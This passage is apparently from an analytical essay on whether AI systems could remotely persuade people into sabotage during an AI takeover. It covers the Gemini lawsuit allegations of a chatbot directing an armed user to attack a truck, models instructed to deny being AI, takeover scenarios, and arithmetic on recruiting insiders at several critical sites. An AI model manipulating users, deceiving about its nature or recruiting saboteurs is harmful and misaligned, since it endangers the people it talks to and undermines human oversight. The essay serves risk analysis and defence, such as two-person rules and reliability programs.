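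*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Margarita Leib and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of whether advice leads people to do wrong. People rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Some people read advice before rolling. Advice that encouraged cheating made them cheat more, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. AI-written advice had much the same effect as advice written by people, whether or not participants were told which they were reading.

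This suggests that people are about as willing to do a small wrong on an AI's advice as on a person's. But lying about a die roll has no obvious victim and no risk of punishment, and many people do it with little prompting. The advice may have worked by giving them an excuse for something they already wanted to do, whereas a person asked to damage a railway usually doesn't want to.

Studies disagree on whether people obey robots as readily as they obey humans. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Derek Cormier and colleagues, 2013), a small humanoid robot or a human experimenter told people to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious task. With the robot, 46 percent continued to the end, compared with 86 percent with the human. In *Obedience to Robot* (2023), Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński used a robot in a shortened version of Milgram's experiment. Ninety percent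 of participants pressed all ten switches, whether a robot or a human gave the instructions.

The later study had only 20 people under each experimenter, so it could easily have missed a sizeable difference. Participants may also have felt that they were obeying the university that had put the robot there. Neither experiment tests obedience to a chatbot, because both robots were physically in the room with the person and an AI on a phone is not. But the experiments do weaken the idea that people will refuse an order to hurt someone just because it comes from a machine.

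### Two trips to Miami

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, killed himself on October 2, 2025. Most of what is publicly known about his conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, comes from a lawsuit that his father, Joel, filed in March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot sent Jonathan, armed, to destroy a truck and kill any witnesses. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

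Gavalas began asking the chatbot ordinary questions about shopping, travel and video games in August, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*. On August 12 he tried the voice version and told the chatbot it was "way too real". Within days he was paying $250 a month for a more capable model. According to the complaint, the chatbot then adopted a romantic persona he had not requested and called him its husband and king. Gavalas came to believe it was conscious and that he had to free it.

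The chatbot also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that when Gavalas sent a photograph of a car's licence plate, Gemini claimed to have traced it to the agents. If these allegations are accurate, a single chatbot played both the loving partner and the insider who could tell him where the danger lay and whom to distrust, roles that usually need different people. In Vyborg and Zaporizhzhia, a second person posing as an officer had to introduce the threat.

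On September 29, about seven weeks after the first voice conversation, Gavalas drove 90 minutes to a storage site near Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear. He expected a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would become the chatbot's body. According to the complaint, Gemini had told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the truck and all witnesses. No truck came. When he told Gemini, it replied that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him, and it called off the mission, according to Peter Beck's report on the lawsuit in the newsletter Court Watch.

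Two days later he went back with his knives. This time, according to the complaint, the chatbot had told him that its body was a medical mannequin in a particular storage room. He tried to get into the room but failed.

None of the reports describes a series of small errands building up to the first trip. Gavalas seems to have gone from talking to an attempted ambush in one step, much as the Russian fraud victims went from a bank transfer to a petrol bomb. But the story he believed had changed gradually, and by late September an attack on a truck made sense within it.

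### Whether Gavalas held back

Reports differ on whether Gavalas balked. The headline of *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) says he "resisted" a call for mass casualties, but the article, written for the Associated Press, doesn't describe any resistance and says only that the truck never appeared. Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* says he waited for it. *Lawsuit: Google's A.I. hallucinations drove man to terrorism, suicide* quotes the complaint as saying the only thing that prevented the attack "was that no truck appeared".

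The second trip also counts against the idea that he resisted. If Gavalas had gone home relieved that there was nobody to hurt, he would have had a reason to stay away, but he returned within two days. He had also passed up most of the chances to back out during preparation, such as when he packed the knives and made the drive.

But the complaint's claim about what would have happened is a guess, and it comes from plaintiffs who need to show a court how dangerous the product was. If a truck had arrived with a driver, Gavalas would have had to attack a person who had done nothing to him. Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse when the learner first demanded to be let out, and Gavalas never reached an equivalent moment. If the chat logs are genuine, his case is good evidence that a chatbot can get a man to arm himself and travel to a target, but we still don't know whether it can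 get him to attack.

His circumstances also make it hard to generalize from his case. He was going through a divorce and had pleaded not guilty to a domestic violence charge he had faced since January 2025. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Miami Herald that he had no history of mental illness, but Chow reports that the police affidavit mentions a history of domestic violence. He may have been less reluctant to use force than most people, and according to the complaint, he was losing his sense of what was real.

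### What Google says

Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play, that Gemini made clear it was an AI, and that it referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint says that in August he asked whether they were role-playing, and that Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next. The Miami Herald notes that the lawsuit doesn't contain full transcripts, so outsiders can't tell whether Gavalas or Gemini introduced the robot, the agents or the idea of an attack.

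Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Beck, the company says that Gemini once tried to end a conversation out of concern for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misunderstood him. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports that the family argues Gemini's outputs are not speech and its design made it dangerous. In July, Google answered that people cannot sue over a "hazard" found in words and ideas, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). These arguments concern whether Google can be liable, so a ruling on them would not necessarily settle what happened in the chats. No ruling has been reported so far.

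According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. Edelson told O'Brien it wasn't clear whether any human reviewer had seen the worst conversations. Google has since said that Gemini will direct users to a support hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. These referrals may help someone in despair but would probably do less for someone who feels he has a mission, and Google says Gavalas had already received them.

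There is also no sign that anyone was cultivating Gavalas, since neither side in the lawsuit suggests that Google or anybody else wanted a truck destroyed. Gemini seems to have improvised a story with a vulnerable user and kept it going. It named real companies and places, so it had some of the local knowledge that Islamic State's coaches lacked. But the truck did not exist, and a system whose goal was to destroy something would have sent him to a real target.

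### A crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, police caught 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he had come to kill the Queen. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, the chatbot answered that it was impressed. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

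Unlike the claims about Gavalas, these facts come from a criminal case in which Chail pleaded guilty, but they are much weaker evidence of persuasion. Chail wanted revenge for British troops' 1919 massacre at Amritsar, and before he started talking to Sarai, he had tried to get military and police jobs that would bring him near the royal family. The chatbot encouraged a plan he already had. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini gave Gavalas a plan he would not otherwise have had, which would be a much larger effect.

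Still, Replika in 2021 was a primitive system that mostly agreed with its users. Its agreement was apparently enough to support Chail, who had told nobody else his plan, though almost any human friend might have objected to it. The chatbot helped keep up his resolve for several weeks, but it could not help him at the castle, where he gave up his weapon when an officer confronted him.

Edelson also represents the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. O'Brien reports that the heirs allege ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. If so, the chatbot would have added to fears that Soelberg already had, which places the case between the other two. Edelson told Chow that the Gavalas case was markedly different because Gemini was sending a user on real-world missions.

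### Company without a body

The clearest change is that an AI can give a target constant attention. The fake officers who phoned Russian fraud victims needed teams to keep up their calls, but an AI can do this alone and keep talking while the target travels. As Gavalas arrived at the storage site, Gemini allegedly wrote, "Welcome to Miami, my King." Mueller doubted that a distant handler could steady a wavering recruit. An AI that talks through an earpiece and sees through a camera would weaken that objection further, though it still couldn't physically stop anyone from leaving.

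Patience is harder to assess, because the WhatsApp experiment lasted only a week. Long conversations may help for a reason largely unrelated to affection. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organization, told Chow that a model's safeguards seem to become more fragile as a conversation continues. But the strip-search caller and the false FSB officers needed between an evening and a couple of months, so a cultivator with a good enough story may not need a year.

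An AI can also talk to a great many people at once, and would not need most of them to be persuadable. This reach may matter more than skill. One Gemini user took it seriously enough to arm himself, but with so many users, that could happen even if Gemini were not unusually persuasive. For the same reason, the case is not evidence of how an average user would respond.

An AI has no body and can't marry anyone, which should make it less persuasive, because people have less reason to make sacrifices for a relationship they expect nothing from. But Gavalas and Chail both expected something. Gavalas went to Miami to get the chatbot a body, so its lack of one was the reason for the attack. Chail believed that he and Sarai would be together after death. These beliefs are rare, and both men were in serious mental distress. An engineer who enjoys talking to a chatbot is unlikely to share them. An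 AI that passes as human doesn't depend on such beliefs, because it can promise to meet next month, as romance scammers do.

An AI also lacks a credible threat, at least under its own name. It can't arrest anyone, although it could reveal what a person has confided. Gemini allegedly frightened Gavalas by telling him that agents were watching him, while presenting itself as his ally. This only works on someone who already believes much of what the chatbot says. It would be simpler for an AI to pose as a police officer on the phone, which has worked well for the callers in Russia.

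Whether it matters that the target knows they are talking to an AI depends on how the AI persuades them. Gavalas and Chail knew and became attached anyway, and people in the die-rolling experiment cheated just as much when they knew the advice came from a machine. Disclosure may therefore offer little protection against emotional attachment or bad advice. But an AI posing as an officer loses that authority as soon as the target learns that there is no officer.

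In the WhatsApp study, no participant knew until the end that one partner was an AI. Afterwards, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though some participants may have partly suspected it during the study and not minded. Telling half the participants from the start would show how much the disguise contributed.

In 2025, telling three leading models to play a human was enough to make them hide that they were AI. After giving that instruction, the researchers asked each model directly whether it was AI. They used five versions of the question, 20 times each per model, and none of the 300 answers admitted it.

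## Whether the acts within reach would be enough for an AI takeover

An AI that could talk strangers into burning cars would be dangerous, but burning cars would not put it in control of a country. How much remote persuasion could help an AI take over depends on what the takeover would require people to do. Published scenarios differ widely on this, and most involve less sabotage than one might expect.

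### What the scenarios ask people to do

In an early scenario by Yudkowsky, retold in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an AI learns to design useful proteins, emails orders to commercial laboratories, and finds at least one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into helping with the rest. Almost all the difficulty is in the science. If the science worked, an AI able to contact millions of people would hardly need to be persuasive, because one helper would be enough.

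Karnofsky's scenario requires more people to help, and for longer. In the Cold Takes essay, humans could still win by shutting down the few places that house most of the AIs' servers, so the AIs need a headquarters of their own. Human allies acquire it in their own names, so the authorities see only private property. Other people might help build robots without knowing that the AIs can take control of the machines. Meanwhile, the AIs mostly behave well and wait until they are strong enough to win.

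AI 2027 is a fictional forecast in which a company called OpenBrain loses control of its AI systems, which gain power through ordinary politics. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using a model that the safety team distrusts. The model's successor advises officials, trades favours and lobbies for more freedom. Workers move to special industrial zones for very high pay and build factories while the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By 2030 robots do the work, and that year the AI kills nearly everyone.

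The forecast leaves out an AI that can talk a typical person into betraying their country, because its writers were not sure that even a superintelligence could do so. They think the story would still work if the AI were no more persuasive than an ordinary lobbyist. Attachment does play a part, since people with access to the AI talk to it for hours a day, and officials would miss it like a best friend. But the AI gets permission from them, and nobody has to sabotage anything.

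Vermeer's team at RAND set a harder test by asking what would kill everyone. In one route described in the Scientific American article, an AI arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of potent greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring. That would take a chemical industry, with engineers and suppliers whom amateur arsonists could not replace in any number.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It argues that about 1,150 deaths, in a country of nine million, were enough to make the Dutch surrender in the Second World War. Taking control is certainly easier than causing extinction. But the Dutch faced an invading army that could clearly have killed many more, and scattered arson attacks carry no such threat.

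The table sorts these tasks by what they require of the people doing them. None of the scenarios above includes the kind of attack in the last row, but it is the kind for which an AI would most need saboteurs.

| Task | Access | Skill | Timing | What must stay secret | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an AI more freedom (AI 2027) | A senior post | That of the existing job | At a few decisions | The AI's aims | Whenever the question comes up |
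| Rent servers and buy land (Cold Takes) | Money and a legal identity | Ordinary business | Flexible | Who will use them | Over months or years |
| Build factories and robots (AI 2027) | A job | A trade, with instruction | Continuous | The AI's aims | Daily, until robots take over |
| Help with one laboratory product (Yudkowsky) | A delivery address, perhaps a laboratory | Depends on the design | Flexible | What the product is for | Once |
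| Make gases that overheat the planet (Scientific American) | Chemical plants | Industrial | Probably years | Production on a huge scale | Continuous |
| Disable several critical sites together | Inside every site | Knowledge of the equipment | Within the same few hours | The plan, until it starts | Once, then again after repairs |

Remote recruits have not carried out anything close to the acts in the last row. The fires in Russia, Israel and Europe mostly hit places that anyone could walk up to. Many did little damage, and the people who lit them were often on camera. The most serious exception, the railway explosion in Poland, involved at least one man with earlier experience of such work.

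Past attacks came closest to what a takeover would need in their timing. Callers posing as officers got Russians to carry out 65 attacks in about two weeks of December 2024, so a persuader can bring about many attacks close together. But those callers could use whoever was ready that day, at whatever building was nearby. A plan that needs attacks at five particular sites can fail if one worker stays at home.

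The first three rows describe lawful jobs that people already do for strangers, so reluctance to commit sabotage hardly matters there.

### Five sites at once

An example with invented numbers shows how hard the last row would be. Suppose that an AI needs five sites to fail together, because any one of them could cover for the others. It approaches 20 workers at each site, and each worker has a 10 percent chance of being willing to act. The chance that all 20 workers at a site are unwilling is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, which leaves an 88 percent chance of at least one willing worker. The chance of a willing worker at every site is

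(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.52.

Ten percent is a high estimate of the share of workers who would be willing to commit a crime this serious. If one percent were willing, the chance would fall from 52 percent to about 0.02 percent.

The AI also needs everyone who refuses to keep quiet. If each of the 100 workers has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none of them does is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

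or about 0.6 percent. To succeed unnoticed, the AI needs both a willing worker at every site and no reports from any of them. If each worker either acts, reports or does neither, the chance of this is

(0.95²⁰ − 0.85²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.003,

or about one in 300. The first term in the brackets is the chance that nobody at a site reports, and the second removes the cases in which nobody there is willing to act either.

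A careful AI would approach workers one at a time and stop at each site once someone agreed. Willing workers are twice as common as workers who would report the approach, so at each site the AI has a 64 percent chance of reaching a willing one first. For all five sites the chance is about 11 percent, far better than one in 300. But this assumes that workers who agree will do the job, and several of Iran's recruits never did the jobs they agreed to. An AI that wanted a backup recruit at each site would have to keep asking, and would lose some of the advantage of stopping early.

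Now suppose that the sites have a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together before a critical step can be taken. The 20 workers at each site form ten fixed pairs, and both members of a pair must be willing. For any one pair the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or one percent, and the chance of a willing pair at every site is

(1 − 0.99¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.000008,

or about 0.0008 percent. The rule has cut the AI's chances by a factor of about 65,000.

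Much of that protection comes from fixing the pairs. If any two willing workers at a site could arrange to be on duty together, the AI would need only two willing people out of 20 at each site, and its chance would be about 8 percent. The two-person rule may therefore be much weaker than managers think at a site where staff can swap shifts freely.

### When one story works everywhere

All these figures assume that workers' choices are statistically independent. In practice, the same AI would probably tell many workers similar stories, and colleagues talk to one another and share grievances.

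Suppose the story has a 50 percent chance of convincing 20 percent of workers and otherwise convinces nobody. The average share of willing workers is still 10 percent. Without a two-person rule, the chance of a willing worker at every site falls slightly, from 52 to 47 percent. With the rule, the chance of a willing pair at every site rises from 0.0008 to 0.2 percent, more than 250 times as high. In the extreme case, the story has a 10 percent chance of convincing everybody and otherwise convinces nobody. The AI's chance of having the willing workers it needs at every site is then 10 percent with or without the rule.

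Partners may also influence each other. With a two-person rule, the chance is about one percent if a willing worker's partner goes along half the time, and about 12 percent if partners always make the same choice. Milgram's participants mostly stopped when they saw others refuse, which suggests that a reluctant partner can be a safeguard. But the mother and son who attacked an enlistment office together both believed the callers.

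The chance that at least one worker reports also depends on whether the workers' decisions are independent. If each of 100 workers independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 0.6 percent. Now suppose they all hear the same story, which is equally likely to be convincing, so that each worker has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, or unconvincing, so that each has a 9 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that nobody reports rises to about 18 percent. For example, workers who believe a security officer gave the order have little reason to call the police.

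The links between workers can also help the defenders. After one report, managers can warn all five sites, and a story that worked before may then fail everywhere. Treating the sites as independent is therefore a convenient starting point, and if they aren't, that doesn't always favour the AI. But a figure as small as 0.0008 percent is unreliable, because it assumes that the five sites would fail independently, when they may well fail for the same reasons.

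### Fewer sites, better targets and more time

One reply is that an AI may need only one act. Under the invented numbers, at one site with no two-person rule, it has an 88 percent chance of finding a willing worker, or 64 percent if it asks workers one at a time and needs to avoid being reported. Insiders have attacked critical sites before. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a man working with the African National Congress who set off explosives in 1982 on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, before the reactor had started operating. It also cites a count of 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at American reactors and reactor building sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders.

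These incidents show that some people in trusted jobs do damage. But none gave anyone control over a country, and a takeover that depends on one act would need far greater consequences from it. Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario includes such an act because it assumes a scientific breakthrough.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable AI has many other options. *Why did you pick this setup?* from If Anyone Builds It explains that the takeover story in their book follows one arbitrary route out of many. If so, blocking one route wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover. But having many routes helps the AI less if they all share a difficult step. For example, ten plans that each need a hidden laboratory could all fail if the AI can't get one.

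An AI might also choose its targets well, which might help it more than months of friendly conversation. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 92 percent of the cases, the sabotage followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. An AI that could read staff messages might find such people quickly. Suppose that it approaches only five workers at each site, that 40 percent of them are willing, and that 5 percent would report the approach. The chance of a willing worker at every site with no reports is then about 20 percent, compared with one in 300 for the original hundred.

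Angry employees are also the ones an alert employer would watch. In the same study, 97 percent of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or colleague, but their organizations ignored the signs.

An AI that waits for years may come to need fewer people, and none once it can maintain and expand itself. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks that could plausibly happen within five to ten years. Waiting wouldn't make five workers at five sites any more willing to help, though, and asking them again would create more chances for someone to report it.

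An AI would have the most use for human saboteurs while it lacked robots, but that is also when widespread damage would harm it most. A general collapse would destroy the power supplies, factories and workforce that keep it running. A narrower act, such as disabling the means of shutting it down, would avoid most of this problem.

Finally, an AI might not need sabotage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop directing events. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how, without anyone having to betray an employer, AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until markets stop producing what humans need.

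An organization's dependence on an AI could protect it from being shut down as well as any saboteur could. A hospital or power company might have the legal right to switch a system off, and staff on site who could do it, but no other way to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as avoidable if organizations keep fallback systems and staff who know how to run things without AI. These measures don't address manipulation, and an organization whose staff no caller could corrupt might still lack them.

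Passive loss of control is as uncertain as the rest, but because it could happen, people's reluctance to commit sabotage isn't enough to make humans safe from a takeover.

### Helpers who do not know

An AI can also avoid people's reluctance by deceiving them about what they are doing. Krook compares an AI that hires people to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan. Each person gets one small job, and the crime is visible only to someone who puts the jobs together.

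A marketplace for such jobs already exists. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on RentAHuman in February 2026. At least 99 came through channels meant for software, though a person may have posted some of them. The site's records labelled all 99 as posted by a human, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether software had posted them. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median task drew 29 applications.

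Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the tasks they judged abusive into six types. Most involved fraud or manipulation, such as opening accounts or impersonating someone. None of the six types involved damaging anything. The closest to sabotage was reconnaissance, with 12 tasks at a median of $10. Seven simple screening rules caught 52 suspicious tasks with one false alarm, but the site had no such screening. An AI could probably get past these rules by describing a harmful job innocently enough.

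Taking a photograph for $10 is very different from carrying a weapon into a guarded place, but Darya Trepova's case is much closer. On April 2, 2023, Trepova, who opposed Russia's war in Ukraine, gave the pro-war blogger Vladlen Tatarsky a bust of himself at a St Petersburg café. It exploded, killing him and injuring 52 others. A court convicted her of terrorism and other crimes and sentenced her to 27 years in prison, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russian woman jailed for 27 years for handing bomb to war blogger* (2024).

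Trepova testified that she thought the bust held a listening device, and DW reports that she assumed the purpose was to learn what Tatarsky knew about the war. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Murder by proxy* (2024) gives her account of how she came to deliver the bust. Roman Popkov, a Russian opposition journalist in Kyiv, kept in touch with her on social media for a year and a half and promised her a chance to work as a journalist in Ukraine. He introduced her to a man she knew only as "Gestalt", who sent her money and instructions for several months. She bought Tatarsky's books and met him several times under a false name. When she worried about what was in the bust, Gestalt reassured her.

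The Moscow Times' *Daria Trepova Sentenced to 27 Years for Pro-War Blogger's Killing* (2024) reports that the prosecutor rejected her account. Popkov admits knowing her but denies putting her in touch with Ukrainian intelligence, and the court did not have the messages that might have settled what she knew. Video from the café offers some support for her account. It shows her smiling a few metres from the bust, and someone who knew about the bomb would probably have left, unless she expected it to go off later.

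If Trepova told the truth, long online contact and a shared cause led her to use a false name to spy on a man. Her handlers still lied to her about the bomb, much as the false fiancé in Odesa lied about the parcel. Once she learned the truth, they lost control of her. She phoned Gestalt, accused him of framing her, and refused his order to go to the airport. A deceived helper may be useful only once, so deception suits a single delivery much better than a plan that needs the same person again.

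An operation in 2007 had a more important target, Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Someone brought in Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed about a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by several years. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has given two accounts of who brought it in. In the first, relayed by NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer, who visited the plant several times as a technician and then returned with Stuxnet on a USB stick.

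The newspaper later identified the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The AIVD had recruited him in 2005, when he already did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes* reports that the malware arrived on a water pump.

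Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* notes that he may not have known what he was installing. His family told the newspaper that he panicked before the attack, which suggests that he knew something was wrong, though any foreigner on a secret mission in Iran had reason to panic. He died in a motorcycle crash two years after the operation, so he cannot clarify what he knew.

Whatever he knew, Natanz is weak evidence that an AI could do the same through messages. A state service found a man with a plausible reason to be in Iran and had about two years to prepare him. The agencies behind the attack also had information about the plant's computers and built software for that particular equipment. An AI might match some of this work, especially the software. But the operation shows how much work a single unwitting delivery can take when the target is well guarded. Even after all that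 work, Iran's programme resumed.

### Two-person rules and reliability programs

A personnel reliability program screens people before they take a sensitive job and monitors them afterwards for signs of trouble, such as drug abuse, a personal crisis or a change of loyalty. In the five-site example, a program that halved the share of willing workers, from 10 to 5 percent, would cut the chance that every site has at least one willing worker from 52 to about 11 percent. The program could also raise the share of workers who report being approached, if they believed that reporting would not count against them.

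A two-person rule also makes secrecy harder, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. Callers who pose as officers tell their targets to keep the matter secret, which is hard for a worker who needs a colleague's help. The colleague may ask who gave the order, or refuse, as the maintenance worker did at the restaurant in Kentucky.

But both people can believe the same lie. If a sealed pump looks like any other pump, a second engineer will install it as readily as the first. Protection against unwitting helpers requires inspecting equipment and checking instructions through a channel the caller doesn't control.

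Coercion can also defeat the two-person rule. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as police officers, took their families hostage and forced both men to help. Prosecutors charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. An AI would need human accomplices to take hostages, but it could threaten two people with exposure or prosecution as easily as one.

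Two insiders may also conspire without being threatened. Such conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, much more than we should expect if insiders acted independently. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Screening can also fail. Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, was a trusted, longtime employee there. A check at hiring reveals little about how someone will respond to a persuader ten years later.

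Continuous monitoring should catch more, but only if people report what they see. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some of them about a coming holy war, but apparently none reported it. Colleagues might find a coworker's friendly attachment to a chatbot even less alarming.

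Rules also weaken when they get in the way of work. At one Russian nuclear institute, emissions from the building next door set off a radiation monitor every Thursday, so the staff turned it off that day, and everyone who worked there knew when it wouldn't detect a theft. A two-person rule can weaken in the same way if one partner signs for both or waits outside because the job is dull.

Most of these programs look for people who have turned against their employer, but an AI could influence someone who has not. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares an AI safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with British guidance on insider risk. The safety case assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring and other controls to catch it. It did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence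 the company's employees, possibly including those responsible for the controls.

Bunn and Sagan recommend having several layers of protection and preparing for all of them to fail. At a nuclear plant, that means being able to restore electricity quickly and keep the fuel under water, whether the cause is a saboteur or an earthquake. Fast repairs would also make the five-site attack harder, because the AI needs all five sites down at once. A crew that restarts one site within the hour would defeat the plan, even without knowing who was behind it.
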